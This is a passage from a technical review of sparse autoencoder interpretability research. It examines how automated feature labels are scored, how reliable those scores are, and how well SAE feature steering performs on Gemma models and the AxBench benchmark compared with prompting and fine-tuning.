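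$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{E}_i \log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_g \log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

The outer average is over prompts $x$. If the label "numbers" has probability 0.02 after normal text and 0.10 after steered text, that prompt contributes $\log(0.10/0.02) \approx 1.6$.

Very strong steering could make the model repeat one word, which would score well because it is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues prevent this by comparing features at equal strength. They measure strength by KL divergence, which is how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities from their normal values. They adjust each feature's coefficient until the average divergence is within about 10 per cent of a target. This also largely solves the problem that steering coefficients differ in scale between layers and features.

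One control replaced the trained SAE with one whose directions were random, and the other shuffled the labels among the features. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 32, real features with their own labels scored higher than either control, and the gap between real features and random directions widened with stronger steering. Scores were generally small in early layers and higher in later ones.

The controls are well chosen. If steering in any direction at the same strength produced text that is easy to label, random directions would score well too. If the scoring model favoured certain phrases after any steered text, shuffled labels would keep much of the advantage.

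### Features that activation-based scores miss

Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that were hard to label from their activating text tended to have somewhat easier effects to label. For example, one layer 32 feature makes Gemma write words about reputation, but its activating text shows no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues call such features output features. A researcher who discarded features with poor activation-based scores would lose some that are useful for steering.

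However, the correlation compares scores for two different labels of each feature. The fuzzing score is for the label written from activating text, while the intervention score is for the label written from the effects of steering. The result therefore doesn't show that labels with high fuzzing scores fail to predict steering effects. Paulo and colleagues could have tested this by giving the activation-based labels an intervention score as well.

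Part of the negative correlation may also come from the prompts. A prompt for a feature that fires on the word "coffee" ends with that word. The normal continuation is likely to be about coffee, so the label "coffee" is already probable and steering can raise its probability only a little. Since a log probability cannot exceed zero, $S$ is at most $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid g)]$, which is small when the label already fits the normal text. This would lower the scores of features with clear activating text, which are the ones that do well on fuzzing. Prompts unrelated to the feature would avoid the problem.

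*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses such prompts, for example "I think", and also matches the KL divergence. But its judge compares three texts, one steered with the target feature and two with random features, and must identify which one the label describes. A correct answer therefore depends on distinguishing the feature's effect from others of similar strength. The input and output scores of Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise separate what activates a feature from what it promotes.

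### How many features were labelled and how many were steered

The "millions" in the title refers to labelled features, and the tests used far fewer. Paulo and colleagues released labels for several sets of SAEs, including a Gemma 2 9B set with about 131,000 features per layer, or about 5.5 million across the model's 42 layers.

| Task | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Writing labels from activating text | Millions |
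| Comparing fuzzing, detection and other activation-based scores | 800 |
| Comparing ways of writing labels | More than 500 |
| Human grading of labels | 81 |
| Intervention scoring | Not stated |

Without the last number, readers can't calculate the uncertainty in the average intervention scores. Paulo and colleagues also don't say how they drew the features, except that they excluded those that fired on fewer than 200 of the 10 million tokens. This filter leaves about 70 per cent of the features in the larger Gemma dictionaries, so results from even a random sample would apply only to that 70 per cent.

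Intervention scoring takes little enough compute to cover many more features. Each feature needs 30 steered continuations and 30 normal ones, so a dictionary of 131,072 features would need about 7.9 million continuations, or at most 63 million generated tokens. Finding the right coefficient for each feature would add to this. A random sample of 400 features would need only 24,000 continuations and would give a good estimate of the average intervention score for all features that pass the filter.

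A high score shows that someone can describe a feature's effect over eight tokens, on prompts where the feature was about to fire anyway. It doesn't show that the text stayed coherent or that steering would introduce the same concept on an unrelated prompt, so even scoring every feature wouldn't answer the main practical question.

### The price of a label

In its July 2024 post, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the API prices of the time, that is roughly 0.09, 0.6 and 13 cents per feature.

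Most of the saving comes from scoring. EleutherAI counted about 780 input tokens to score a label on five examples with detection or fuzzing, compared with about 24,000 with simulation.

The low totals seem to assume five examples per feature, which makes each score very noisy. Paulo and colleagues later reported that fuzzing 100,000 features with 100 examples each cost $676 with Llama 70B and about $6,200 with Claude. At those rates, fuzzing alone would cost about $10,000 with Llama or $93,000 with Claude for 1.5 million features. Simulation with Claude, predicting one token at a time, would cost about $3.3 million, so the newer scores are still much cheaper.

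None of these estimates includes steering. Public directories have labels for whole dictionaries because labels are cheap, but that doesn't show how many of the labelled features anyone has steered.

### Whether features fire on similar text

Detection and fuzzing start from text on which the feature is known to fire and test whether the label fits. They can miss cases where the feature stays off on new text that fits the label perfectly. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*.

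For each feature, Tian and colleagues collected 15 short passages on which it fires, including the ten on which it fires most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini read these passages and wrote ten new ones with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The researchers didn't give GPT-4.1-mini the feature's label, because a vague label would produce unsuitable passages and make a good feature look insensitive.

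The study started with 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It excluded features that fired too rarely to give 15 examples and features that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity.

Of these features, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test. The new passages should have activated these features, but 82 of the features (about 6 per cent) fired on half or fewer of the passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

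Tian and colleagues tested whether the failures could be due to GPT-4.1-mini writing poor passages. Reviewers, who weren't told where each passage came from, compared 62 passages that failed to activate their feature with the original examples. They rated 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 per cent for passages that did activate the feature. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero despite good labels, and for three of them the reason may be that the new passages put the relevant words too near the start.

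If the 10,000 features were a random sample, the 6 per cent figure has a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 7 per cent. That figure applies only to features that passed the filters and had a high-scoring label. The filters removed 79 per cent of the sample, including features that depend on longer passages, which may well be less reliable.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 at about a million. One known cause is that a specific feature, such as one for algebra, can fire in place of a general one for mathematics. Results from a small dictionary may therefore overstate how well a large one trained on the same layer would perform.

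Low sensitivity matters more for ablation than for adding the decoder direction. If a feature for harmful requests fires on only a fifth of them, ablating it has no effect on the other four fifths, but adding its decoder direction could still be a good way to produce the concept.

Labels can also fail to carry over between languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the content. These features missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English, and nothing in their labels indicated this. Because Karne chose features that already worked in two languages, features in general may do worse.

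### Whether the scores are reliable

Label scores used to choose features for steering need to stay much the same when the test is repeated. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring of about 250 features in each of two models, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, and they count a share below 0.5 as poor.

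When they drew a new random set of activating examples from the same text, the value for detection was 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other. For fuzzing it was 0.35 and 0.16, and for simulation it was slightly below zero on both. The ten features with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Rewording the labels barely affected detection scores but changed fuzzing scores a lot.

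Average scores were much steadier. On the smaller model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. The scores are therefore more useful for describing a whole dictionary than for choosing features from it. Steering the ten features with the highest label scores may amount to steering ten arbitrary ones.

The test items also have problems. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 random GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public directory that runs a version of EleutherAI's code. In 91 per cent of the activating examples, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A simple rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was 97.9 per cent accurate, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that read the labels.

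Neuronpedia doesn't store the markings, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. A second rule, which only counts the marked tokens, was 96.9 per cent accurate and is less affected by errors in the rebuilt markings.

Chen found little sign that the language models used the middle-token shortcut, although only 16 items per model could have revealed it. A control by Paulo and colleagues gives some reassurance, because random labels scored 0.51 in their fuzzing test and a scoring model that relied on the markings alone would have scored much higher. The shortcut is a bigger risk when training a scoring model on such items, since training would reward the model for ignoring the label.

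Even accurate labels may not distinguish features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 101 features shared the label "plural nouns". Features with the same label can respond very differently to steering, as Ronge and colleagues found with their three "references to coffee" features.

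## Input scores and output scores in Gemma 2

A researcher can use a feature's decoder direction to work out which words the feature should promote, and then check whether steering promotes them, instead of relying on label scores. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) turned this check into a score that needs only one steered run of the model per feature. They calculated it for features drawn at random from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

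### The logit lens

A language model converts its last activation into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the token is to come next. To compute the logits, the model rescales the activation, then multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies these two steps to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between.

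A decoder direction has as many numbers as an activation, so the same steps work on it:

$$\ell(d_i) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

LN is the rescaling step. Arad and colleagues take the 20 tokens with the highest logits as the list of what the feature promotes. For one feature in layer 22, the top five are all forms of the word "hair". The calculation uses no input text, so it gives a list for every feature in a dictionary, including the dead ones.

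### How the two scores work

The input score measures whether the words that activate a feature are also on its list. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 passages on which the feature fires strongly and found the most strongly activating token in each. If $T$ is this collection of tokens and $L$ is the list of 20, the score is

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score compares a normal run on the prompt "In my experience," with a steered one. Steering raises the feature by ten times the value of the most active feature on that prompt, so every feature in a layer receives the same increase. In each run, Arad and colleagues find the token from the list that the model ranks highest. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

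$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p \qquad\qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. A feature's list includes "salt" and "salty". The most strongly activating token is on the list in 5 of 50 passages, so the input score is 0.1. In the normal run, "salt" is the highest-ranked token from the list, at rank 4,000 with a probability of 0.00001. In the steered run it has rank 2 and a probability of 0.30. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, about the size of Gemma's,

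$$P_{\text{normal}} = \left(1 - \tfrac{4{,}000}{256{,}000}\right) \times 0.00001 \approx 0.00001$$

$$P_{\text{steered}} = \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{256{,}000}\right) \times 0.30 \approx 0.30$$

so the output score is about 0.30.

The rank barely affects the output score. At most 100 tokens can have a probability of 0.01 or above, so any such token ranks in the top 100 and has a rank factor of at least 0.9996. In practice, the score is the rise in one word's probability after one prompt.

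### A random sample from every layer

Arad and colleagues used the dictionaries with about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs. They drew 100 features at random from each layer, which gave 2,600 for the 2B model and 4,200 for the 9B model. Since the dictionaries are all the same size, an average over the 2,600 features is a fair estimate for all of the roughly 426,000 features in the 2B model's 26 dictionaries. A percentage from the whole sample is accurate to within about 2 points, and a percentage for a single layer to within about 10. Input scores exist only for features with at least 20 recorded passages, so results that use them leave out dead and very rare features.

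The scores changed sharply with depth. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features between these two regions scored low on both.

A layer 8 feature with "primary" at the top of its list had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The "hair" feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at moderate strength produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and steering it at high strength produced only the word "hair".

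A feature can respond to recognisable text and still have an input score of zero. For example, a feature that fires on "Gate" in "Golden Gate" and promotes "Bridge" would score zero because "Gate" is not on its list of promoted words. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so a feature that helps to predict the next word will usually fire on different words from the ones it promotes. For this reason alone, we should expect few features to have both a high input score and a high output score.

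Arad and colleagues report that features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. They support this with a scatter plot in which most features lie close to one axis or the other. They give no percentage, though a count from their random sample would have given a good estimate for the whole set of dictionaries.

Steering the exceptions can produce a related word instead of the expected one. Steering a layer 18 feature for "contact" (input score 0.87, output score 0.22) made Gemma write repeatedly about "lenses", and a layer 20 feature for "mission" produced "statement". Both words are further down the features' lists, so they count as successes in the output score. Arad and colleagues checked this pattern using a measure of how often two words occur together. Features with input scores of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that commonly accompany their top word, whatever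 their output score. The researchers suggest that features with two high scores may be worse for steering than the output score implies, although the check covered only 100 to 200 word pairs per model.

### Steering after low scorers are removed

To test whether the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues steered each feature on 50 neutral openings, such as "She saw a", at 12 strengths. They measured success as the average number of tokens from the feature's list in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. For each feature, they discarded strengths that gave more than three such tokens, which usually meant repetition. From the remaining strengths, they chose the one that best balanced success and fluency.

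Without any filter, the texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 list tokens each. About 60 per cent of the features had output scores below 0.01, and removing them raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average was between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

Some of this gain comes from depth alone. The later layers averaged about 0.8 before any filtering, so a researcher could get part of the benefit by avoiding the early layers, without calculating a score. But the filter also raised the average within the later layers, again to between 1.1 and 1.4.

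The main weakness of this experiment is that the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success. The prompt used for the output score, "In my experience,", is also one of the 50 openings used to measure success. The result shows that a quick test on one word predicts a longer test of the same kind. This is useful because the longer test takes 600 texts per feature, but the result doesn't show that steering produces a concept that a person would recognise.

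Arad and colleagues avoid the problem in a second experiment, which runs the AxBench benchmark on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. AxBench pairs concepts with SAE features and uses a language model, in this case Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to grade steered text for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
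| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues' filtered scores are 86 per cent higher than their own unfiltered scores at layer 20 and 21 per cent higher at layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare the filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that the benchmark's creators reported. The comparison with their own unfiltered run is fairer, because the creators' results differ from theirs in the instructions used and may also differ in how the judge graded them.

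The relationship is also uneven. At layer 20, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered average steering performance, so the features it removed had steered better than the ones it kept. This may be noise, because the sample of instructions was small.

Researchers disagree about how well activations predict which features steer well. Arad and colleagues conclude that activations have little predictive power. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) partly supports them, finding across several tasks that the features with the highest activation statistics are not the best ones to steer. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected features by how well their activations matched the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, and these features steered well. Adding an output score filter with a threshold of 0.001 gave only a "rather modest" improvement. Activations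 may be a good guide when researchers match them to reliable human tags, but a poor one when a language model has guessed the label from a few passages. If so, the output score would be most useful to people who have only automatic labels.

### From the filtered features to the dictionary

Like Khan and colleagues' filters, an output score threshold limits a result to the features that pass. Researchers need to report what share of features pass so that readers can work out the range of possible success rates for the whole dictionary. To use invented percentages, suppose that 40 per cent of all features have output scores of at least 0.01, and that steering works on 80 per cent of those. The rate for the whole dictionary would be 32 per cent if steering worked on none of the other features, and 92 per cent if it worked on all of them.

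Arad and colleagues report what share of features passed the filter in their main experiment but not in AxBench, so the score of 0.546 could describe half of the benchmark's features or a twentieth of them. Each concept comes with one feature, so the filter also removes concepts, and a user would have no feature for steering towards those. The conference abstract's claim that filtered SAE steering matches supervised methods is therefore hard to accept, because the published scores for those methods cover all the concepts, while the filtered SAE scores cover only the concepts whose features passed.

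The share that passes also depends on depth. The 40 per cent figure combines all layers, and the share must be much lower in the early layers, where most output scores are close to zero. Anyone who steers at a single layer needs the figure for that layer.

Features that fail the filter may still have some steering effect. If all features average about 0.55 list tokens per text, and the 40 per cent that pass average about 0.95, the rest average about 0.3. Counting them all as failures would understate how steerable the dictionary is.

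Researchers can score every feature instead of using a sample to estimate the share that passes. Computing the output score took six seconds per feature on one GPU, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 27 hours, and all 26 layers of the smaller model about a month. Researchers could then also divide the dictionary into groups by score and steer a random sample of features from each group, instead of discarding those with low scores.

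### Labels written from effects on output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, made the comparison that Paulo and colleagues left out, by putting labels based on activating text and labels based on outputs through the same two tests. They compared three ways of writing a label:

- MaxAct uses the passages that activate the feature most strongly, as most existing pipelines do.
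- VocabProj applies the logit lens to the decoder direction and gives a language model the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
- TokenChange steers the feature on 32 random passages and gives a language model the tokens whose logits change most on average.

The text a feature fires on and the words it promotes can complement each other as evidence about the feature. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

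For the input test, a language model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. In the output test, as in *SAEExplainer*, a judge picked the target feature's text from three options, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The sample contains 40 features drawn at random from each layer of each SAE, 4,160 of them from Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs work on the model's main activation and others on the output of the feed-forward block in each layer. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the output test.

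| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, main activation | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward block | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, main activation | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward block | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

The sampling makes these numbers unusually informative. If the judge guesses at random whenever a label doesn't help, a pass rate of 49.2 per cent means that the label identified the steered text for about 24 per cent of features, compared with about 35 per cent for VocabProj on the same features. So for most features in these Gemma dictionaries, each kind of label was not enough for the judge to pick out the feature's effect from three short sets of text. In GPT-2's feed-forward block, labels from activating text did no better than guessing.

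On the output test, VocabProj, which bases its labels on outputs, scored slightly below MaxAct in two of the four rows, although both gaps are within the margin of error. On the input test, MaxAct usually scored well above both alternatives.

Combining the evidence improved results on both tests. For Gemma, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent. Giving a language model all the raw evidence worked better on the input test, while joining the finished labels end to end worked best on the output test.

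Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 Gemma features side by side. The two labels were similar for 41 per cent of the features and had no clear connection for 13 per cent. For the rest, either one label was a broader version of the other or the two described different parts of what the feature does. All these labels had passed both tests, so mismatches are probably more common in the dictionary as a whole.

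Output-based labels can also be given to dead features, which have no activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote prompts from the tokens these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from the main activation and 9 per cent of those from the feed-forward block. Most of the successful prompts contained only the start-of-text marker and one other token, so many of these features may still never fire on ordinary writing. Even so, a study that excludes dead features may miss some that are useful for steering.

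### Effects that a word list can miss

The output score is measured after the steered activation has passed through all the later layers, but it is based on tokens chosen with the logit lens, which skips those layers. If later layers turn a feature's contribution into something else, the score measures the wrong tokens. TokenChange is better in this respect because it records which tokens actually change.

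*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives evidence that this gap matters most in the middle of a model. Billa tested five kinds of task on Gemma 2 2B, such as completing "Paris is the capital of". At layer 15, the logit lens recovered none of the answers, while a small trained network recovered more than 70 per cent of them for every task. Steering at the middle layer with vectors built from example prompts had no effect on these tasks. For 24 simpler concepts, the rank correlation between the logit lens's best accuracy at any layer and how well such vectors steered was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

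These results suggest that many low output scores reflect real failures to steer. However, Billa measured steering by the probability of a single correct token, the kind of effect the logit lens predicts best. His refusal vector worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A low score in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that a feature cannot change behaviour.

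Some features may act mainly by activating others. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) traces a layer 14 feature that fires on praise such as "highly recommended" through a chain of closely linked features to layer 17. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) records how steering changes a fixed group of later features as well as the logits. If steering a feature has a large effect on later features but a small one on the logits, the output score may well underrate that feature.

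Changes of style are hard to detect because they can be spread across many words. Suppose steering a feature makes text more formal by raising the probability of 100 formal words by 0.005 each. This shifts half of the model's probability, but the feature would fail a threshold of 0.01 because no single word gains enough. A feature that makes the model present both sides of an argument, or write shorter paragraphs, might have no typical words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for their labels, which cannot easily describe features that track a token's position in the text.

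The choice of prompt is also a limitation, because a refusal feature might have a large effect after a dangerous request and almost none after "In my experience,". Gradient attribution can estimate a feature's effect on any output a researcher can express as a number, such as the probability of refusing, but the researcher still has to choose the right output and prompts.

To measure how much the output score misses, researchers could steer a random sample of low-scoring features on varied prompts and have judges grade whole texts for tone, stance and format as well as topic. Even 100 features would be informative, because if none of them changed the text consistently, we could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3 per cent of the low-scoring group would do so under the same test.

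## AxBench and the choice of a feature for each concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler ways of finding a steering direction. Its judge grades whole texts, so it can detect a change of topic even when none of the expected words appear. SAEs scored far below prompting and fine-tuning. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that SAEs steer much better when researchers choose and label the features differently. Both results may be right, because they concern different sets of features.

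### Concepts taken from feature labels

Wu and colleagues took AxBench's concepts, and the SAE feature for each one, from Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma Scope dictionaries. They sampled 500 labels for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each label became a concept, and the feature with that label was used to represent it. For a feature labelled "references to coffee", the task would be to produce text about coffee by steering with that feature.

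This design helps SAEs because every concept comes with a feature. A user who starts with their own concept may not find a feature for it, just as Templeton and colleagues found none for many London boroughs. But SAEs can also score worse under this design when a label is wrong. Prompting needs only the words "references to coffee", and the trained methods learn from example texts about coffee, while the SAE depends on the label being true of one particular feature. If the feature with that label actually tracks the letters "coff", steering with it could change every text and still fail. AxBench therefore tests a feature and its label together, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that label quality is a limitation.

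AxBench also chose features without relying on the labels. For each concept, it used example texts to find the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The score was the chance that a text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The features with matching labels averaged 0.695, and the features chosen from example texts averaged 0.917. So for many concepts, the feature with the matching label was far from the best detector in the dictionary.

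### Three grades and their harmonic mean

Each method had to answer everyday requests, such as questions and writing tasks, while bringing in the concept. The judge grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. If any grade is zero, the score is zero.

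Jørgensen and Hansen give examples of both outcomes. They turned up an alcohol feature and asked Gemma how to say "good evening" in French. Gemma answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave this 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. When they turned up a China feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, Gemma recommended the Forbidden City. The feature had the effect its label suggests, but too strongly. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

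Steering can therefore have large effects and still get a low average. We can also use the average to estimate roughly how many texts scored above zero. Any such text scores at least 1, from three grades of 1, and at most 2. If a method averages 0.2, between 10 and 20 per cent of its texts scored above zero, and the rest got a zero on at least one grade.

The judge also makes mistakes. In a task about an ambiguous sentence on chicken, steering with a "cavalry" feature made Gemma mention a hungry horse, but the judge gave the concept a zero. It also gave a zero when a "training" feature made Gemma fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish students tended to give some higher grades than GPT-4o-mini, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favours particular methods. If the judge is equally strict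 with every method, its mistakes lower all the scores without changing the methods' ranking much. Having people regrade a random sample would show how large a correction the scores need.

### SAE steering compared with other methods

The table gives average scores over the four combinations of model and layer. The last column follows from the scoring rule.

| Method | What it does | Average score | Texts scoring above zero |
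|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks the model to include the concept | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | 37–74% |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | 31–62% |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single steering direction | 0.543 | 27–54% |
| DiffMean | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| SAE, matching label | Steers the feature that carries the label | 0.165 | 8–17% |
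| SAE, chosen with example texts | Steers the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 8–16% |
| Linear probe | Steers along the direction of a trained classifier | 0.098 | 5–10% |

SAE steering did better than the linear probe but worse than DiffMean, which needs only two averages and a subtraction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also steers along one direction. Its score shows that a single direction can work much better than the SAE features did, at least when it is learned from labelled examples.

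The two SAE rows show that features chosen using example texts were much better at detecting the concepts but no better at steering. This agrees with Arad and colleagues' finding, based on their input and output scores, that the features that respond to a word are often not the ones that promote it.

These averages cover far more features than most steering results do. Even if scores varied between concepts as much as the scale allows, a random sample of 500 would put the average for one layer within about 0.05 of the true value. So if Wu and colleagues drew the labels at random, the low SAE scores extend to the labelled features in those dictionaries. They don't extend to unlabelled features, or to the same features with better labels.

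### Matching features to human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used 11 of its forums, including ones for cooking, law and sports. A post on the sports forum might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature fires. If the share exceeds a threshold, the feature predicts the tag. They then compared the predictions with the real tags, using a version of the F1 score, which rewards a feature for firing on most posts with the tag and on few others:

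$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN} \qquad\qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ counts correct predictions of the tag, $FP$ counts false alarms and $FN$ counts missed posts. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. The weight $w$ makes scores comparable between common and rare tags.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature predicts the tag for 50 of them and for 10 other posts. The ordinary F1 score, with $w = 1$, would be $100/(100 + 10 + 50) = 0.63$. Here $w$ is about 10, so the score falls to 0.40. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the low value of $\pi_0$ helped a great deal. They suspect this is because people often leave out tags for topics they mention only briefly. A large penalty for false alarms favours high thresholds, so that a post counts only when the topic takes up much of it.

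They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. They steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features. With 11 forums, this gives at most 550 features per layer, or about 0.4 per cent of the dictionary.

On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, roughly 0.6 on the same model. Prompting still did better overall. The gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept grade alone, so much of the remaining difference arises because steering makes the output less fluent or worse at following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be less useful in products than in research.

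Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums. Results were mostly similar on layer 17 and on the chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics forums, which they had not used for tuning, so the gain is unlikely to come from tuning to the test. But they could not steer another model, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, well with the Llama Scope SAEs, although Ronge and colleagues had used those SAEs to steer a Llama 3.1 model in their examples.

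### Where the higher scores came from

Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once. They clamped the features and chose a coefficient for each, whereas by their account Wu and colleagues used a single value for all of them. They also used sparser dictionaries, different features and different labels.

As a baseline, they evaluated 100 random features with the original Neuronpedia labels. The scores were largely consistent with those in *AxBench*. If better steering settings were the main cause of the gain, these features should have improved too. Sparsity also made little difference when they tested it separately. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the choice of features and labels.

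Part of the selected features' advantage in steering comes from the features themselves. When Jørgensen and Hansen used the original Neuronpedia labels for both selected and random features, the selected features still steered better, even without the filter on output scores.

The new labels also contributed. A human tag may describe a feature more accurately, and may also name an easier subject. For example, "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long automatic label about some type of phrase. Prompting also improved with the new labels, and more accurate descriptions of features can't explain that because prompting uses no features. But easier subjects don't fully explain the results, because SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept grade.

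This still conflicts with *AxBench*, where choosing features from labelled texts did not help steering. The most likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each of 500 fixed concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches and drop every tag that no feature matched. Real posts with human tags may also be better evidence than texts written by a language model.

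We could test this explanation by choosing the best feature for every tag with at least 50 posts and reporting all the scores. If the average stayed close to LoRA's, supervised selection would work for most tags. If it fell back towards 0.165, most of the success would come from being free to choose the concepts.

### The objection about labelled data

Much of an SAE's appeal is that it learns its features without labels, so it can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. Choosing features with tagged posts gives up some of this advantage. Someone with enough tagged posts about baseball to find the right feature could use the same posts to compute a DiffMean direction or train a LoRA.

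The objection also affects the comparison of scores, because the LoRA score comes from the concepts in AxBench and the new SAE scores come from Stack Exchange tags. Prompting did better on the tags than on the AxBench concepts, so LoRA and DiffMean might too. To show that SAEs match LoRA, Jørgensen and Hansen would have to train LoRA on the same posts and test it on the same tags.

Still, the objection doesn't refute their main point. They used the tags only to find the features and set the steering strength, and the decoder directions came from unsupervised training. If a direction learned that way makes Gemma write about dinosaurs, the dictionary contained a usable feature for dinosaurs that the automatic label had failed to identify. This matters more than whether LoRA would steer better to anyone who wants to know what an SAE has learned.

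Researchers can also select features without labelled texts, for example by using output scores. The score in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) measures how steering changes the model's confidence in its next token. Selecting features with it raised AxBench scores for all three models tested, most of all for the smallest. Some methods select several features for a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* adds features whose representations are similar to those already selected, and reports better steering on several models and tasks. AxBench allows only one feature per concept, so it may underrate a dictionary that splits a concept into several narrow features.

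### The best feature and a typical feature

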